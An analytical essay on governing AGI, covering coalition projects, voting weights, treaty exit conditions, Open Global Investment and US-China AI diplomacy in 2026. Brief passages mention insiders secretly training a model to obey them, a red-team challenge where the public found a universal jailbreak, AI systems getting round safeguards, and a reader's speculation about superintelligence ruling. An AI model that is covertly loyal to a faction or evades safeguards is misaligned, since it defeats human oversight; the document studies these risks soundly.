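Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, considers how an AGI project's governing board could gain power over other countries. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whom it obeys. The obvious choice is the board, which would settle anything the AI's written instructions left unclear and could rewrite them. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control AI far more capable than anyone else's. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. The board could still give power back, for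 example by handing the model's weights to other governments, but nobody could force it to.

Whether an AI project could end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that nobody knows any of these. They think a private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its model. A coalition would be harder to threaten, since it would have more military power, fewer rivals and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Adding members removes much of the outside pressure on the project, so the members would have to restrain it themselves.

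MacAskill and Hadshar recommend a project run by a coalition of democratic governments under openly temporary rules. They would fix each country's voting weight in advance. With one person, one vote, a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, which advanced AI might make possible through digital citizens or artificial wombs. Giving each country one vote would give a nation of 3.4 million people about a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. Fixed weights avoid both problems but could become very unfair as populations change.

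They prefer democracies to a worldwide vote partly because the United States would probably refuse to give up so much power. They also argue that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from escaping dictatorship. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a rise of eight orders of magnitude, while including all 8 billion adds only one or two more. This way of counting is strange because it makes replacing a dictator with a committee of ten as big an improvement as extending the vote from 800 million people to everyone alive.

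Their other evidence is a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. That gives some reason to worry about a global vote, though survey answers may not predict how governments would vote on an international board.

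The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9 per cent of the world's people. He and Hadshar want everyone else to receive large benefits and believable promises that the project will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise, countries that expected a world government might steal the model, neglect safety to catch up or attack data centres. Providing the benefits is fairly easy, but the promises are harder to believe because a board that can rewrite the AI's instructions can also remove any protections for outsiders they contain.

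### Would the members restrain each other?

The main argument for a coalition is that several governments are harder to corrupt than one. A footnote in Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the forum version of the same note, gives a simple model. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian aims. If *n* leaders would have to cooperate to turn the project into a dictatorship, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ, which is well below 1 per cent for four countries.

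The formula holds only if the leaders' aims are independent, but a war, mass unemployment or AI-driven propaganda could push several democracies in the same direction at once. The last column of this table includes a 5 per cent chance of a shock that turns every leader authoritarian, while keeping each leader's total risk at 20 per cent.

| Leaders who must conspire | Chance if independent | Chance with a 5% common shock |
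|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 5.0% |

A coalition is still much safer than a single government, and its advantage grows over time, but adding members soon stops helping. If each country chose a new leader every four years and the risks were independent, a single country would have a 67 per cent chance of at least one authoritarian leader over twenty years. The chance that four countries would all have one at the same time during that period would be under 1 per cent.

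The model is useful only if *n* is the number of governments actually needed. In MacAskill's plan, the United States has a majority for ordinary decisions, so *n* is often one. Forethought argues that letting other countries influence only a few important decisions makes the project feasible and avoids bureaucratic problems. Even where the plan requires six founders to agree, an American president who seized the data centres on American soil might not need their agreement.

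The model also does not cover abuses that the members agree on. Nine democracies might stop each other from setting up a dictatorship but still vote together to take most of the resources in space, or to keep poorer countries dependent on them.

### Capture by insiders

Governments might also lose control to the people running the project. The companies hired by MacAskill's project would understand the AI far better than the board did. A small group might secretly train the model to obey them. Dividing the weights among the founders would not prevent this, because the model they eventually unlocked would already obey that group. The founders would need their own experts to watch the training.

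National projects have the same weakness, and fewer people watch them. Bostrom points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Truman did not learn of it until he had gone from vice president to president. In a private company, the chief executive could outwit the board or ignore it once AGI gave him enough power. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the government to step in before then, which would produce a national project set up in haste.

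One reader of the forum version objected that even loyal AI would not leave humans in charge for long. The reader argued that leaders who controlled a superintelligence could use it to make themselves far more than human, and that an AI that permanently protected human rule would itself be the ruler. The reader concluded that the AI would have to delete itself after showing governments how to prevent another superintelligence. This is speculative, but it suggests that a board's formal power to approve decisions may give it little control if its members can no longer understand what they are approving.

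### Deadlock and poor decisions

Giving members a veto makes the authority harder to capture but also makes decisions harder to reach. Suppose each of nine founders has an independent 70 per cent chance of supporting a proposal. At least six will support it 73 per cent of the time, but all nine will do so only 4 per cent of the time. MacAskill's requirement of six founders therefore seems a reasonable compromise.

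If releasing a model requires a supermajority, deadlock among members keeps it inside the project, which is usually the safer mistake. But if stopping a dangerous training run requires one, deadlock lets the run continue. An authority could let a small number of members pause a run for a few weeks and require a larger vote to resume it, though a member could abuse that power to win concessions on other issues.

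Speed adds to the difficulty. Bostrom compares a fast takeoff to a military campaign, in which commanders in the field must rely on their own judgement because nobody can write rules quickly enough. The outcome then depends more on the values and competence of a few people, whichever body employs them.

| Danger | Joint authority | National project | Competing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture by one government | Harder if partners have real vetoes | One government already controls it | The host government may seize a company |
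| Capture by insiders | Several governments can inspect | One government inspects, perhaps in secret | Boards, investors and the host government can object |
| Deadlock | Serious if many members must agree | Less likely | Each company can act alone |
| Slow or poor decisions | High risk of bureaucracy | Secrecy may hide mistakes | Quick decisions, but rivals create pressure to cut corners |

A joint authority offers more protection against dictatorship than a national project, but it makes decisions more slowly. It may also create a concentration of power that would not exist if AI were left to private companies. MacAskill tentatively prefers it to both. In the Forethought note that describes his plan, he says his main doubts are that the arrangement is unusual, that it could lead to bad decisions and bureaucracy, and that it could concentrate power. He says these doubts are strongest when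 he compares it with well-regulated companies.

### How could the agreement end?

If governments want the monopoly to be temporary, they have to decide what would end it. Finke reviewed nine arms-control and environmental agreements and found none that listed criteria for deciding whether the treaty had done its job. The agreements mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

Finke compares seven possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. He rates them on whether they track the real danger, whether members can tell when someone has met them, how much freedom they leave each state, and how well similar conditions have worked before. He gives the most weight to tracking the danger, followed by national freedom.

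| Condition | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
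| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that members specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness includes both safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. It is the best guide to the danger, but it is hard to define. A council of experts could decide when the world was ready, but governments might not accept its judgement. Members could instead set technical tests, but these can mislead. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system. None found a method that worked on all ten test questions, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

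Counting incidents is simpler, and one database recorded 370 in 2025. But a government that wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident on purpose, and a low count under a ban would not show that more powerful AI was safe.

Requiring a global AI project would not really end the monopoly. Finke assumes that everyone outside the project would stay under the original limits, so the agreement would change from a ban into an authority that builds AI. He warns that if the condition names a state that must take part, that state gains considerable power to keep the agreement in force. Suppose the limits could rise only once both the United States and China had joined the project. The country that was behind could refuse to join while it caught up in chips, or demand a larger share in return for joining. Naming no states would avoid this, but the project might then start without China.

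Finke recommends a fixed period of five years. A new organisation's conditions for relaxing the limit would cover loss of control of AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on these conditions by the end of that period, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire. This gives the opposite power to a state that wants to race, which could block both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests a chosen group of members could approve the next phase if unanimity seemed too unlikely. Governments would then have to agree on who belonged to it, and the United States and China would both insist on a place.

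A time limit also doesn't guarantee that the monopoly would end. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That suited most of them, but an AI authority could become permanent in the same way, leaving its founders with privileges that were meant to be temporary.

### Interim rules and a convention

MacAskill wants permanent rules within five years of AGI. He and Hadshar argue that nobody can yet design a good world government for the period after AGI, and that people will do better with more thought and help from advanced AI. This is a good reason to avoid permanent rules now. But the interim board would choose the instructions for the AI that advised everyone on replacing the board. The draft treaty also has no fallback if members miss the deadline, so the United States could benefit from delay, as it did at Intelsat.

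MacAskill proposes an earlier negotiation in another Forethought note, *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*. A panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, would declare when the intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month once the panel made that declaration. Other countries could send delegates to help draft treaties if they verifiably paused too and had not stolen model weights or taken other aggressive action.

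Delegates would discuss restrictions on AI, but also new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, how democracy could survive once machines replaced soldiers and police, how people would keep economic power without jobs, and what rights digital beings should have. They might agree that all further AI development should happen in an international project, so the convention could create an authority as well as limit one.

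The timing is better than in the interim plan. MacAskill wants the declaration to come before any country has become far stronger than the rest, while threats to withhold equipment are still effective. Governments would know more than they do today and would have better AI to help them. An announced starting point would also give politicians a definite time to act during what might otherwise be a gradual change.

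But one month is very short. The San Francisco conference that finished the UN Charter took two months in 1945, and its delegates started from a draft the great powers had prepared the year before. MacAskill also expects much of the drafting to happen beforehand, and says the delegates could extend the pause. If the American lead over China is seven months, as Finke estimates, a one-month pause seems unlikely to erase it, but several extensions might.

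He accepts that the plan works best in a takeoff lasting months or a few years. If takeoff lasted days, the delegates would arrive too late unless the pause started automatically. He also expects the United States to have the final say at the convention, and it could later ignore treaties that nobody could enforce. He hopes it would keep its word anyway, or that the treaties would include a way to enforce them. One reader worried that governments might neglect present dangers while waiting for an intelligence explosion that never came, or make generous promises because they expected never to have to keep them.

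### Open Global Investment

Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, companies would build AGI and investors around the world would hold the shares, without a new intergovernmental body. The host government could block unsafe models, but would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell their shares. Dispersed data centres and shared kill switches could make confiscation harder.

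The main argument for this model is that property law already exists. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, and foreign owners can sue in American courts, which may make shares safer than rights under a treaty. Rich and powerful people in many countries would also have a financial reason to oppose a seizure. Investors could provide most of the funding. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, an online summary, estimates that governments could set the model up in months, compared with years for a project modelled on Intelsat or CERN.

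Bostrom argues that it would also be less unequal than an American national project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the worldwide figure would be 0.96. The figure for share ownership today is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the companies' profits could spread the gains further.

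Profits can be shared widely while founders keep control. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If founders held 1 per cent of all shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the lowest class, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. The numbers are only illustrative, and Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely, but existing owners have good reasons to keep control.

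Legal protection may also be weakest when it matters most. In the 1870s the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux, in breach of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million, but the Sioux refused it because they wanted the land back. Foreign shareholders in a seized AGI company might likewise win money but still lose their influence over superintelligence. Bostrom says countries could get the strongest protection by combining property rights with treaties and shared physical control of the data centres.

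The computer engineer Wei Dai objects that the model would reward people for increasing the danger. He says he turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, and by August 2025 it was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion. Bostrom replies that it may be wrong to confiscate wealth from people who followed the existing rules, though governments could tax very large gains more heavily.

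Other critics say the model does too little about misuse and AI that escapes control. Bostrom answers that both the company and its government could stop a dangerous project, whereas a national project has only one check. The second check helps when there is a single company, but if several compete, a company that stops may lose business to another. Bostrom says the model is not meant for people who want to halt AGI altogether.

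With several companies, there would be no monopoly to end, but also little chance of a coordinated slowdown. With only one company, the United States could license it and ban its domestic competitors, but China could keep building. Bostrom concedes that shares would not currently persuade American rivals to give up their own programmes. He thinks shares might persuade them if one company was so far ahead that competing was plainly futile and would only leave less time for safety work. Governments could then sign a treaty that turned the company's lead into an agreed monopoly.

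## How willing are governments to agree?

Governments can easily praise cooperation on AI, so their concessions are better evidence of their willingness to agree than their statements. Six steps lead from ordinary diplomacy to an agreed monopoly, and each generally requires a government to give up more than the one before. The table shows how far governments had gone by early December 2026.

| Step | What a government gives up | United States and China | Other governments |
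|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Officials' time | A dialogue, agreed in September | Many summits and statements |
| Warning of incidents | Some secrecy | A channel, with no published rules for using it | A call for shared reporting |
| Shared testing | Information about its methods, perhaps its models | A planned exchange of testing practices | A common framework, promised by six states |
| Limits on development | Speed | Nothing announced | A call for a body that would convene states when AI passes set thresholds |
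| A joint project | Money, staff and some independence | Nothing announced | The European Future AI Initiative |
| Exclusive rights | Its own frontier programme | Nothing announced | Nothing announced |

These steps don't have to happen in order. Scher and colleagues want limits without a joint project, while the European initiative is a joint project that doesn't restrict anyone else's training. But the United States and China, whose consent matters most, have barely reached the third step.

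### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China have talked about AI on and off for three years. According to Fudan University, their presidents agreed in November 2023 to start official talks, and the first round took place in Geneva the following May. The delegations were badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. Trump and Xi Jinping took up the idea again in Beijing in May 2026. At a summit in Washington that September, they agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents.

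Despite its name, the dialogue covers AI in general and not just systems far beyond human ability, because Trump's administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".

Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious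 physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's criterion but not Chan's.

Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and would need people who could judge the reports. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a Beijing university, is concerned that strategic competition will overshadow the dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims.

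Even a communication channel between governments that worked well would not restrain anyone's AI research. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It probably made an accidental war less likely, but the two countries still roughly doubled their combined stock of nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s.

### A speech, a chip rule and a summit

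On 10 November the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected officials in the dialogue with China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that neither country should have any illusions about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange is a modest start on shared testing. Learning how a rival tests its models reveals much less than testing them yourself, and it doesn't commit either government to act on a bad result.

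Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). Nvidia's H200 is the best chip China can still buy under licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

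The chip rule had more immediate practical effect than anything in the speech, and it was meant to preserve an American lead. Such controls could later support an agreement, since the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. If the United States uses them only to hold China back, they serve the other route to a single centre of control, in which one side wins.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. In the Chinese accounts, his remarks were about safety, not slower development. At the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

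Their positions were perhaps closer than this suggests. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation, although it described no specific safety mechanism. After the summit, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) also quotes his condition that the rules not "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

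That condition would rule out most forms of an AI authority. But Trump could still make a bargain with one other leader despite his dislike of global regulation. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would create a council that begins with only the United States and China.

The most definite result of the meeting emerged the next day, when Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement released after the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account mentioned human control in general but no limits on military systems. It also recalls that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons in human hands. The promise Bessent described is much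 broader than that agreement but less certain.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has explained how their agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The agreement might allow a commander to approve a whole operation at once, or it might require a commander to approve every strike. Under the looser reading, both armies could automate almost everything else. Frudd reports that the American Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

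### Two governments that expect to win

After Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes that and expects to win will demand a lot in return for sharing control. Under the joining condition, a government that puts its chance of winning at 90 per cent, and thinks a race is no more dangerous than a joint project, will join only if it gets at least 90 per cent of the project.

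Bessent said the United States was "obviously" ahead in AI and that China was probably many years behind in chips. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators, by contrast, thought the Americans wanted talks because they feared China was gaining the upper hand. The commentators and state media also expected that further controls would push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

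Both sides have reasons to exaggerate in public, and commentators don't decide policy. But if the two governments privately believe something similar, they are in the same position as the two optimists in the joining condition, who could reach a deal only if both thought a race very dangerous. Trump has called AI "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that need watching. He may have to change his mind about the danger before a share in a joint project would interest him.

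The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably take up much of the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that a trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and quotes consultant George Chen as saying farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls. The wider summit may not help much either. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources as saying the United States had hollowed out the G20 agenda and regarded Miami mainly as a setting for the two leaders.

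Talks between the American and Chinese armed forces suggest that even a much simpler agreement can take a long time to reach. Officers met in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. They were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, and differing views within the American administration had slowed them down, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two countries have had an agreement to consult about military safety at sea since 1998. They have no comparable agreement to build on for inspecting AI data centres, which would involve far more sensitive information.

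### What other governments have asked for

On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its main requests are that companies accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, that governments coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and that UN members "explore creating an international institution". This institution could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

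By the next day, leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed, along with the European Commission. Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Such a body could inspect AI developers but would not replace them. It could become a licensing authority if states let it block dangerous training runs, but the signatories did not ask for that power.

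The leaders also did not propose a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the appeal is not binding and that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds. A year earlier, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, had asked for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Three months before that deadline, the leaders were still asking other states to consider whether to create an institution.

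*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed the Dutch appeal by 22 September. Of the nine founders in MacAskill's proposed coalition, only Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands were on the first list of signatories. The appeal contains no threat to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines from countries that refuse oversight.

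France joined a more practical effort on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed too, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They promised to set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.

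The Paris declaration is useful because it brings governments and developers into the same testing effort, and American companies joined even though their government did not. But Google, Meta and xAI were not among the first signatories. The European Union's AI Act is already firmer. It requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to test them and report serious incidents, wherever the companies are based. Neither the declaration nor the Act requires a company to hand frontier development over to somebody else.

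Other countries are also joining groups led by the two rivals. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* describes Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains, which had grown to 26 signatories by November. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, and its membership soon rose from 29 countries to 37.

Pax Silica includes Japan and South Korea, two of the chip suppliers that Belfield's coalition would need. It shows that the United States can bring these countries together on AI hardware. But it is a non-binding political declaration meant to secure supplies, and a government can sign it without giving up any of its own AI training.

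Some countries avoid choosing between the two groups. Kazakhstan belongs to both and also signed the September appeal. Australia signed a new Pax Silica declaration and then agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety. An authority that offered such countries good access to AI might recruit them fairly easily, but it would still lack one or both of the states whose programmes it most needed to stop.

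Britain may provide the next opportunity for a wider deal. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. Many governments will be willing to discuss testing and incident reports, but far fewer could stop a frontier training run if they wanted to.

### What the companies want

Many people in the AI industry want governments to do more. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, over 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on 29 July. They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control them.

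Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

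None of these steps requires companies to merge or hand their models to an international project. A coordinated slowdown would let each company keep its business and its position among competitors, but an authority might hire one company and close the others' frontier programmes. So support for a slower pace is weak evidence that companies would accept a monopoly, especially one run by someone else.

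Placing evaluators inside a company is still a real concession, because outsiders can see how the company works and may publish something embarrassing. Slowing down is harder, because companies that agree to it among themselves may break competition law unless governments permit it. Amodei's second step therefore probably needs help from an American president who has promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

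### The limits of present relations

Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September result may already be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on, given their present relationship. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to concede much. He told a panel that talks could still help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also expected no breakthrough in November, but thought a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones.

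Events since September mostly support McGuire. Shenzhen produced a broader but unwritten promise about military AI, and the United States tightened its chip controls the same week. Both governments seem willing to reduce accidents as long as this doesn't slow their own development.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council expects a much more abrupt change, with AI mistakes continuing to kill people until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He was discussing military AI, but his argument also applies to frontier development. The leaders who signed the September appeal cited recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards and breaking into real systems, so less serious incidents have already helped prompt calls for oversight. A disaster that killed thousands might persuade governments to accept limits, or to build stronger AI for defence.

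Some American politicians already want limits on AI. In November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her view is far from American policy, and a treaty would need the support of two thirds of the Senate. But if a shock changed public opinion, politicians like her would already have a proposal to put forward.

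McGuire's view is probably the better guide to the next year or two, since neither Trump nor Xi has publicly offered to give up anything essential to his country's AI programme. Liao's view is a reason not to assume this will last. After a disaster, the two governments could announce a pause within days, and some company leaders have already said they want to slow down. Sharing control would take much longer, because the United States and China would have to agree on votes, data centres and inspections while each was unsure whether the other had stopped.
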